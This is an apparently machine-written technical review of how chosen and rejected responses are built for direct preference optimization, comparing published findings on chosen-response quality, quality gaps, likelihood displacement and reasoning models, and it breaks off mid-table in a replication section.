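# Building Preference Pairs for Direct Preference Optimization: The Choices and Their Effects on Results

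## Preference pairs and how DPO learns from them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for which response is better. Training raises the model's probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a separate model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both stages by minimising a single loss function on a fixed set of comparisons.

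Standard DPO has no separate reward model in the training loop, so the model learns what makes an answer good or bad from the preference pairs alone. Whoever builds the pairs has to decide how good the better response must be, which model writes the responses, who labels them, how much the two responses should differ in quality, and how many pairs to use. Published results conflict on several of these choices, most sharply on whether the quality of the better response matters more than the gap between the two.

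### What a pair contains and how people make one

A preference pair is one prompt with a *chosen* response and a *rejected* response. Here is an invented one:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey? |
| Chosen response | The journey takes 2 hours and 25 minutes. |
| Rejected response | The journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. |

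Preference labels are relative, so a pair of bad answers, one slightly less bad, has the same format as an expert answer paired with nonsense. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that some public datasets contain only these binary labels, so users can't tell how much better the chosen response is.

DPO normally comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains the model to imitate good responses by raising their probability. DPO starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the *reference model*, the baseline against which later changes are measured. The SFT examples can be unrelated to the preference data or can be the chosen responses themselves.

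Most pipelines for making pairs follow roughly these steps:

1. **Collect prompts.** The builder gathers questions and instructions, removes duplicates, and ideally drops prompts that the model already saw during SFT.
2. **Get candidate responses.** One or more models, or people, answer each prompt, often several times. A pair is *on-policy* if its responses come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model). It is *off-policy* if other models or people wrote them. Mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, also exist.
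3. **Score the candidates.** People can do this, or a *reward model*, which a developer has trained to give a response a numerical quality score. An *LLM judge* is a language model with a prompt that tells it to score or compare responses. For some tasks a *verifier*, such as a unit test or a match against a known answer, settles correctness automatically.
4. **Pair them.** A common rule sets the best-scoring candidate against the worst. Another sets the best against a random one of the rest.
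5. **Filter.** The builder discards pairs whose label looks wrong or whose prompt is poor.

Wrong labels are common enough to justify filtering. Djuhera and colleagues ran an independent reward model over five open preference datasets, and in four of them its preference matched the label in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Reward models also make mistakes, so not all of these mismatches are labelling errors.

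### The loss and the gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability it assigns to a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are tiny, so the calculations use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model. The *DPO margin* of a pair is

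$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l), \qquad \Delta_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, and $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected response. Beta is a setting that scales the difference. The loss for the pair is

$$L = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

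The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its value here is the model's implied probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. This follows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which every item has a score and the odds of one item beating another depend only on the difference between their scores. In DPO, the score of a response is beta times its change in log-probability. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, accordingly treat DPO as ordinary yes-or-no prediction of the label from the pair.

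Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters gives

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Gradient descent steps against this gradient, so each pair moves the parameters in the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability, minus the direction that raises the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this step. It is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order, so a pair the model already orders confidently contributes little.

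The subtraction matters for anyone writing pairs. In the train example both responses open with "The journey takes 2 hours and". Those tokens follow the same prompt in both, have the same probabilities and the same gradients, and cancel exactly. The whole update comes from the minutes and whatever follows them. (Identical words that come *after* the first difference cancel only in part, because the text before them is no longer the same.)

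Some numbers, with beta at 0.1:

| Situation | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Both down | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Wrong direction | −10 | +10 | −2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |

In the second row, the difference is 5 − (−15) = 20, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives a margin of 2. The weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.12, so the pair now affects the update about a quarter as strongly as it did at the start.

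At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5, as in the first row. A pair with a large difference in quality therefore starts with the same weight as a pair with almost none. The loss contains no term for the *quality gap*, meaning how much better the chosen response is. The gap can affect training only indirectly, through the text of the responses and the reliability of the label.

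Beta controls how soon a pair loses its influence on training. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a lead of 20 in log-probability, a factor of nearly 500 million in relative probability. Spread over two responses of 100 tokens each, this is a shift of only about 10 percent in the probability of each token. At a beta of 1, a lead of 2 gives the same margin, and the model stays much closer to the reference. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that practitioners often set beta between 0.03 and 0.1.

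### Where training would end up

The gradient describes one step. Pan and colleagues also worked out the distribution that minimises the loss once training has gone all the way. They assume that, for a given prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected response comes independently from another, $\pi_l$. The optimum is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

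To get the new probability of a response, the ratio of how often it appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected is raised to the power 1/beta and multiplied by the reference model's probability for that response. The results are then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and beta is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Frequency among chosen | Frequency among rejected | Ratio | Reference × ratio | After rescaling |
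|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Answer A ends with a probability of 0.82, well above its 0.6 share of the chosen responses, because it is also rare among the rejected ones. Answer B appears equally often among the chosen and rejected responses, so the data show no net preference for or against it. Its probability still falls from 0.30 to 0.16, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and A's has risen.

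If only the rejected column changes, so that the rejected answers have the reference model's own frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the result is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, which is the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues point out that this holds in general when beta is 1. If the rejected answers instead have the same frequencies as the chosen ones, every ratio is 1 and the model doesn't change, however good the answers are. The model learns only from differences between the two distributions, including differences unrelated to quality. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, or come from a different model with its own habits of phrasing, those differences affect the ratio too.

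When beta is 0.1, the exponent in the formula is 10, and A in the example would end with more than 99.99 percent of the probability. Real runs, which usually make one or two passes over the data at a small learning rate, stop far short of that, so the formula is better for predicting which way the probabilities move than how far.

The other caution is that the formula assumes the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Builders often take two responses from one pool and label the better one, which breaks this assumption and can make the formula far off. Say every pair contains answers D and E, and raters prefer D three times out of four. D then makes up 75 percent of the chosen responses and 25 percent of the rejected ones. At beta 1, the formula would multiply the odds of D over E by 9. The true optimum multiplies them by 3, because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference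 matches the observed 75 percent.

For data of this kind, Pan and colleagues give a different rule, again for an idealised model. A training step raises a response's probability when its average win rate in the data is higher than the current model predicts, and lowers it when the win rate is lower. Training settles when the two win rates match, which in general has no simple closed-form solution. The choice of responses in the pool can also matter. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) observe that for some preference-learning objectives the optimum does not depend on how responses were sampled, but that this independence is fragile because it relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

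Real preferences need not satisfy that assumption. If raters prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 75 percent of the time, any scores that fit both rates imply a 90 percent preference for A over C. If the raters actually prefer A to C 75 percent of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that, given some bounds on the preferences, this kind of mismatch sets a lower bound on the achievable loss, and that a bigger model does not reduce it.

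### When the chosen response loses probability

In the third row of the margin table, the chosen response has lost 5 in log-probability, which makes it about 150 times less likely than before training. Its margin over the rejected response is still the same as in the row where it gained 5, and the weight and loss are the same too because they depend only on that margin.

In practice, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall during training even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) described a tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

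Since probabilities must sum to one, the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and the DPO loss has no term that controls which ones. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen response, for example a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trace the problem to pairs whose two responses are too similar in the model's internal representation. A falling loss or a growing margin is therefore weak evidence that the model now produces better answers. The log-probability of the chosen responses and the quality of the model's outputs are also worth tracking.

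### Data, model and tests that recur in the experiments

**UltraFeedback** is an open preference dataset whose original version has four responses per prompt, with quality annotations from GPT-4. This lets an experimenter keep the prompts fixed and change only how the responses are paired. Djuhera and colleagues classified about half of the dataset's prompts as requests for information.

**Tülu-3-8B-SFT** is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by the Allen Institute for AI (Allen AI), before any preference training. The SFT data are public, so researchers can check that the model didn't see their DPO prompts during SFT.

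**Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2** tests general conversation. An automatic evaluator compares responses, and the score is a win rate corrected for response length. Tülu-3-8B-SFT starts at 12.7 in Pan and colleagues' tests.

**IFEval** measures how accurately a model follows instructions. The same model starts at 74.3.

**GSM8K** is a set of math word problems, scored by the share of final answers that match exactly. The starting score is 76.8.

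DPO changes scores on these benchmarks by different amounts. In Pan and colleagues' runs, it raised AlpacaEval by more than 20 points in the best cases and GSM8K by about 5, so a two-point gain on one is not equivalent to a two-point gain on the other. Baselines also differ between laboratories. Djuhera and colleagues applied SFT to Llama 3.1 8B themselves, using the Tülu data, and measured 72.5 on IFEval and 76.2 on GSM8K before any DPO. Their GSM8K prompt included five worked examples, while Pan and colleagues used eight. Gains over a study's own starting model are safer to compare than final scores from different studies.

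## How good the chosen response needs to be

A builder can buy chosen responses from experts or a large commercial model, or generate them with a small open model for almost nothing. Studies disagree about whether the expensive responses produce a better model. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO's results depend largely on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the rejected ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a quality gap between the two responses can be enough to improve the *student* (the model in training), even when the student already writes better answers than either of them. Both groups ran their main experiments on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the choice of student doesn't explain the conflict.

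### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from another open dataset, Open Assistant 2. For each prompt they gathered five responses from the datasets and from Mistral models, scored them all with one reward model, and ranked them Best, High, Medium, Low and Worst.

In one set of runs, the rejected response was always Worst and the chosen response varied from Low to Best. In another, the chosen response was always Best and the rejected response varied from High to Worst. The table shows the UltraFeedback results. Reward scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. The gap is the difference between the two mean scores.

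| Chosen / rejected | Mean chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low / Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium / Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High / Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best / Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best / Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
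| Best / Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best / High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5, while worsening the rejected response raised it only from 33.6 to 36.5. The quality gap between the two responses also widens as the chosen response improves, so the first comparison mixes two effects. But Best over High has the narrowest gap in the table and still scores almost 8 points higher than Low over Worst, so the gap can't fully explain the AlpacaEval results. On IFEval and GSM8K, models trained on these two datasets score within half a point of each other, with Low over Worst slightly ahead.

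AlpacaEval is the only benchmark where scores rise with each step up in chosen quality on both UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, although Pan and colleagues describe steady gains on every benchmark. GSM8K and IFEval both drop by 0.7 on UltraFeedback when the chosen response goes from Low to Medium. IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) drop slightly between Medium and High on Open Assistant 2. Each score is an average of three runs, and drops this small may be noise.

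Good chosen responses didn't guarantee a gain either. On Open Assistant 2, all of these datasets lowered the IFEval score, even those whose chosen responses were all from the Best tier. The smallest drop was from 74.3 to 72.7.

### Changing the gap while the chosen responses stay the same

To separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap between chosen and rejected responses, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses. Four of them combine a large or small gap with better or worse chosen responses. The other two keep the chosen responses from an existing dataset but change the rejected ones.

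| Dataset | Mean chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, better chosen | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Large gap, worse chosen | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Small gap, better chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Small gap, worse chosen | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |
| Chosen from row 1, closer rejected | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Chosen from row 3, worse rejected | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |

When the gap between chosen and rejected responses was nearly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points in the large-gap datasets and 7.1 in the small-gap ones. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison (33.0 against 31.6) and 0.8 in the other (29.2 against 28.4).

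These gains come from score changes of different sizes, so they are easier to compare per unit of change. Raising chosen quality by one unit added between 2.3 and 4.0 AlpacaEval points, still clearly more than the 0.3 to 0.9 points added by widening the gap by one unit.

Pan and colleagues also attribute 3.0 to 4.6 points to the gap, based on a comparison of the first four rows. The chosen responses in those rows differ in quality too (−2.98 against −3.56, for instance), so the two swapped datasets give a cleaner estimate. Throughout the table, a reward model defined quality and another automatic evaluator graded the outcome, so some of their agreement may come from similar preferences about conversational answers.

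### Rejected responses that the student writes itself

Pan and colleagues show theoretically that DPO behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the student writes a new rejected response at every step.

The argument starts from the weight $\sigma(-m)$ that scales each pair's update. Near a margin of zero it is roughly $1/2 - m/4$. Take the constant part first. With every pair weighted by 1/2, the rejected half of the update tries to lower the probability of whatever the student writes, in proportion to how often the student writes it. Averaged over many samples this does nothing, because probabilities must sum to one and the student can't lower all of its own answers at once. Only the chosen half survives, and it is the ordinary SFT update. The $m/4$ part mostly adds a pull back towards the reference model. Together they give

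$$\nabla L \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left[-\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution has moved from the reference model's.

The linear approximation is accurate only for small margins. At a margin of 1, it gives a weight of 0.25, close to the true value of 0.27. At a margin of 2, it gives 0, while the true value is 0.12. The equivalence therefore weakens as training increases the margin.

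In the matching experiment, DPO and continued SFT both used the Best responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, 74.5 on IFEval and 79.7 on GSM8K, while continued SFT scored 35.8, 74.1 and 79.5. On Open Assistant 2, the AlpacaEval scores were 19.0 for DPO and 18.7 for continued SFT. Pan and colleagues take these close results as support for their view that the chosen responses set a ceiling.

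That reading doesn't fully fit their earlier runs. Ordinary DPO on the same UltraFeedback chosen responses, with the Worst responses as rejected, scored about the same as SFT on AlpacaEval (36.5) but 3.2 points higher on MMLU, 3.3 higher on IFEval and 5.1 higher on TruthfulQA. So the student learned something from the poor rejected responses that it didn't learn by imitating the good ones.

### Pairs in which both responses are weak

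Geng and colleagues test the claim that DPO can improve a student beyond the quality of the chosen responses, even when those responses are no better than what the student already produces and SFT on them hurts or at best does nothing.

Their first evidence came from UltraFeedback. They removed every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on head-to-head votes, and trained two Llama models on the rest. SFT on the remaining chosen responses cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5.

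A second experiment used the number of bold section headings in a response as the measure of quality, with more headings counting as better. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which writes 5.9 of these headings on average.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
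| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-section responses lowered its section count towards three. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the count to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The two control runs rule out DPO itself as the cause of the added headings, since reversed pairs lowered the count and equal pairs left it almost unchanged.

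This is strong evidence that a chosen response doesn't cap what DPO can produce. It also shows that DPO can overshoot. The student produced 81 headings, which is too many, because the pairs trained it in a direction without indicating where to stop.

The next test used chosen responses that were no better than what the student could already write. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then used its answers as the chosen responses and those of a 3B model from the same family as the rejected ones. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 is small, but the order of the three results fits the hypothesis.

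### Small models against the Tülu 3 data

The large-scale test compared pairs written by two small models with the preference data for Tülu 3, Allen AI's open model. In the Tülu 3 data, strong models wrote the responses and GPT-4o scored them. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the student model, but had one small model and the next-smaller model in its family answer every prompt. They always used the larger model's response as the chosen one and the smaller model's as the rejected one, without a judge.

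| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO | Student's GSM8K | Student's AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

Models trained on the best cheap dataset matched those trained on the expensive one on average across eleven benchmarks, although GPT-4o rated the cheap dataset's chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44.

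The label "weak" only partly fits Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about equal to the student on average but much better at competition maths (63.1 against 31.2 on the MATH benchmark) and somewhat better at code and general knowledge. Some of what the student gained from that dataset could therefore be ordinary learning from a stronger model. The 1.5B dataset is a cleaner case because its chosen model solves only 66.2 percent of GSM8K problems, yet the student still improved from 76.0 to 79.8. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on GSM8K, about level with the student. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild* that SFT on its answers lowered the student to 70.3, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.5.

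Always labelling the larger model's response as chosen mislabels some pairs, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, and its labels matched the size labels on 80.5 percent of pairs. DPO on the relabelled pairs gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 with the size labels, so relabelling didn't help overall. The GPT-4o scoring for the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000.

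The result also held for a different student. OLMo-2-7B-SFT rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with pairs that prefer Qwen 3B responses over Qwen 1.5B responses, and to 54.8 with its own, more expensive preference data.

### Twenty-one pairings of the same model family

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, which gives 21 ways to pair a larger model with a smaller one. Geng and colleagues trained the student on each of the 21 resulting datasets and had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

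The average gap between chosen and rejected responses predicted the student's final score well up to about 0.55, and wider gaps brought no further improvement. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve despite its different origin. One dataset fell below the curve. Its chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, the only source of chosen responses that was much weaker than the student.

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than it was before DPO, even though their chosen responses were excellent. During these runs, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this fall does the most damage when both responses are far better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

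For each chosen model, they also took the best DPO result across the rejected models and compared it with SFT on the same chosen responses. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and stronger models helped more. DPO helped even when the chosen responses came from a weaker model. Its gains grew with the strength of the chosen model until that model reached the student's level, then almost stopped growing. DPO with a 3B model's responses as chosen beat SFT on a 72B model's responses, but the student had already been through a lot of SFT on strong data, so more SFT may have had little to add.

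Picking the best run per group favours the large models, since the 72B model had six possible partners and the 3B model only two. The large models gained little even with that advantage, which makes the plateau more convincing.

### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the sum. With the random inputs they assume, the classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weight vector and that of a perfect classifier.

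Two teachers label the same inputs, and one is more accurate than the other. Training raises the student's probability of the better teacher's label and lowers its probability of the worse teacher's label. Where the teachers agree, the two updates cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. On those inputs, the better teacher is right more often than not, even if it is a poor classifier overall.

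Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of a classifier's angle to the perfect one, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is guesswork, with subscripts $c$ and $r$ for the better and worse teachers and 0 for the student. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

The left side is the useful signal, which depends on the difference between the teachers and on how much the student still has to learn. On the right, $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' mistakes matches the student's mistakes. If the teachers' comparison favours an error the student already makes, training reinforces that error.

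If the student is 80 percent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is 0.28 × 0.35, or roughly 0.10. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn teachers with these accuracies satisfy the condition, because errors in random directions rarely align when there are many features.

Language models learn from overlapping web text and sometimes from each other's outputs, so unlike random draws, a student and its teachers may well share mistakes. The proof also uses a simplified loss that lacks DPO's reference model and its shrinking weights on pairs the model has already learned, and it requires the student to stop training before it absorbs the teachers' errors. The theorem explains why a gap can help, but not the plateau at 0.55, because under it a wider gap always helps more.

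### Responses that appear nowhere in the data

Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, which seems to rule out what Geng and colleagues observed. If the theorem held for real models, DPO could never teach a student an answer better than the ones in its pairs.

The proof assumes that training can change the log-probability of each response independently, but probabilities must sum to one. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.2 for the chosen one, 0.3 for the rejected one and 0.5 for an unseen one. If training multiplies the chosen answer's weight by 2.72 and divides the rejected answer's weight by the same number, the weights become 0.54, 0.11 and 0.50. These add up to 1.15, and dividing by that total lowers the unseen answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.43. If the chosen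 answer had started at 0.1 and the rejected one at 0.4, the same change would have raised the unseen answer's probability to 0.54.

This correction alone doesn't change the theorem's main conclusion. The probability of every unseen answer changes by the same factor, so DPO still couldn't favour a good unseen answer over a bad one.

Shared parameters are a more serious problem for the theorem, which describes a lookup table with one entry per response. A language model uses the same weights to produce every response, so an update that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. In the heading experiment, no response in the 3-over-2 pairs had more than three bold sections, yet the student ended up writing 81. Likelihood displacement is another sign that training changes the probabilities of unseen responses. The theorem's conclusion therefore doesn't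 carry over to neural networks. The practical advice that Pan and colleagues draw from it, to include strong responses in the data, still holds because it is based on their experiments.

### When the chosen responses set a ceiling

Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimum, given in the previous section, can reconcile much of this. It depends on how often a response appears as chosen relative to how often it appears as rejected. Pairs labelled by model size fit its independence assumption well, since two models write the responses separately and no judge decides which one is chosen.

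Imagine a prompt with one right answer and one wrong answer, and a student that is right 70 percent of the time.

| Chosen model is right | Rejected model is right | Student after DPO at beta 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 70% (the student itself) | 50% |
| 70% (the student itself) | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 70% (the student itself) | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% |

In the first row, the odds of the right answer are 1:1 among chosen responses and 1:3 among rejected ones, so DPO multiplies the student's odds by 3, from 7:3 to 7:1. The student is then right 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the model that wrote the chosen responses and 25% for the model that wrote the rejected ones.

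If the rejected responses come from the student, as in the second and fourth rows, the student ends up exactly as good as the chosen model. Pan and colleagues describe this ceiling, and it explains why their version of DPO with fresh rejected responses resembles SFT. The ceiling doesn't apply if the rejected responses come from a weaker model. In the last row, two strong but similar models give a smaller gain than two weak but different ones.

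Real prompts have countless wrong answers, so the table and the formula are only guides to direction. The table also predicts a gain for strong, similar models, but Geng and colleagues saw a loss with the 72B pairs. Something the formula leaves out, perhaps displacement, must explain that loss.

### Why the measurements still disagree

The two groups measured quality differently. Pan and colleagues used a reward model with an open-ended scale, and their smallest average gap was 1.02 (Low over Worst on Open Assistant 2). Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 5, and gains stopped at a gap of 0.55. There is no conversion between the two scales. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past the point where gains stop, the small effect of widening them is what Geng and colleagues would expect.

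The two studies may also cover different ranges of quality. In the Qwen experiments, improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they matched the student's level. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt against one another, not against the student's own answers, so some of their lower tiers may fall below the student's level, where both groups agree that quality matters.

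Differences in benchmarks explain another part of the conflict. Pan and colleagues report their headline effects on AlpacaEval, which is one of eleven benchmarks in the other group's average. The effects are smaller when averaged over the five UltraFeedback benchmarks. Going from Low to Best chosen responses adds 4.4 points, and going from High to Worst rejected responses adds 2.3. The chosen side still matters more, but the ratio is about two to one, compared with nearly four to one on AlpacaEval alone.

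But the AlpacaEval results don't consistently favour better chosen responses either. Training on the Qwen pairs gave a score of 36.1, against 32.8 for the Tülu 3 data, even though the Qwen pairs had lower-rated chosen responses. One possible reason is that the chosen and rejected responses in the Qwen pairs differed in a consistent way, because one model wrote every chosen response and one smaller model wrote every rejected response across 271,000 prompts. The tiers in Pan and colleagues' data mix responses from many models, and the average score gap doesn't show how consistent the differences are. Neither group tested this explanation.

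The results agree more about how to build pairs than the papers' titles suggest. Chosen responses well below the student's level hurt performance in both sets of experiments. Pairs of responses with nearly equal quality are poor training data, and Pan and colleagues accept this too, since their formula gives no signal when the two distributions match. It is still unclear whether chosen responses far above the student's level are worth paying for, but the case for them is strongest when the goal is better open-ended conversation.

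### Reasoning models and the same question

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended this question to models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. They trained Nemotron-8B as the student on pairs built from 16,500 maths problems.

One dataset took its responses from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and used a checker to label correct solutions as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. The other used unchecked responses from two small reasoning models, with s1-7B's as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected. SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 responses made the student better and SFT on the s1-7B responses made it worse, but DPO on either dataset improved it by a similar amount. Geng and colleagues had found the same pattern in a different domain with a different student.

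Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and tried stronger and stronger chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. Maths scores hardly changed, but scores on science questions and code, which were not in the training data, kept improving. They credit the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. An LLM judge scored how well each reasoning step follows from the last on a 1-to-5 scale, and the average gap rose from 0.96 with s1-7B as the chosen model to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. But the chosen responses also got better as the gap widened, the same confound as in the runs with a fixed Worst response, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of chosen-response quality.

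Another experiment tested whether a chosen response is good because its final answer is right. Nemotron-4B wrote all the responses, and every condition used the same 3,500 problems. The student started at about 71.1 percent on maths.

| Chosen / rejected | Science score after DPO |
|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect | 57.26 |
| Incorrect / incorrect | 57.09 |
| Correct / correct | 56.72 |
| Incorrect / correct | 56.63 |

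All four combinations of correct and incorrect responses raised the maths score, to between 71.9 and 73.0. Pairs with a correct chosen response and an incorrect rejected one did best, and pairs with two incorrect responses did worst. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning and a smaller part from correctness.

That may be too strong. A pair that prefers an incorrect answer to a correct one has a reversed label, and reversed labels hurt in both of Geng and colleagues' controls. The differences in Lee and colleagues' experiment are around a point, and they kept the best-performing checkpoint from just before each run converged, which can itself produce a small apparent gain. The experiment does show that a correct final answer makes less difference than one might expect in data of this kind, but it is weak evidence that labels can be reversed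 without harm.

One set of 16,500 pairs took its chosen responses from s1-32B and its rejected responses from s1-3B. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest judged gaps came within 0.65 points of the 60 percent that the full set reached on hard maths problems. Ranking pairs by the step-to-step logic of the reasoning was the most reliable way to choose them. But selecting for large gaps on a 1-to-5 scale also selects for good chosen responses, because a gap of 4 requires a chosen response scored 5 and a rejected response scored 1.

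### Replication and use in open models

In the most direct replication, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues built pairs from about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, with the larger model's answer as chosen. They used only source models that were weaker than the students. The scores are averages over MATH, GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

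| Pairs | Qwen3-8B | Tülu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 72.5 | 69.3 |
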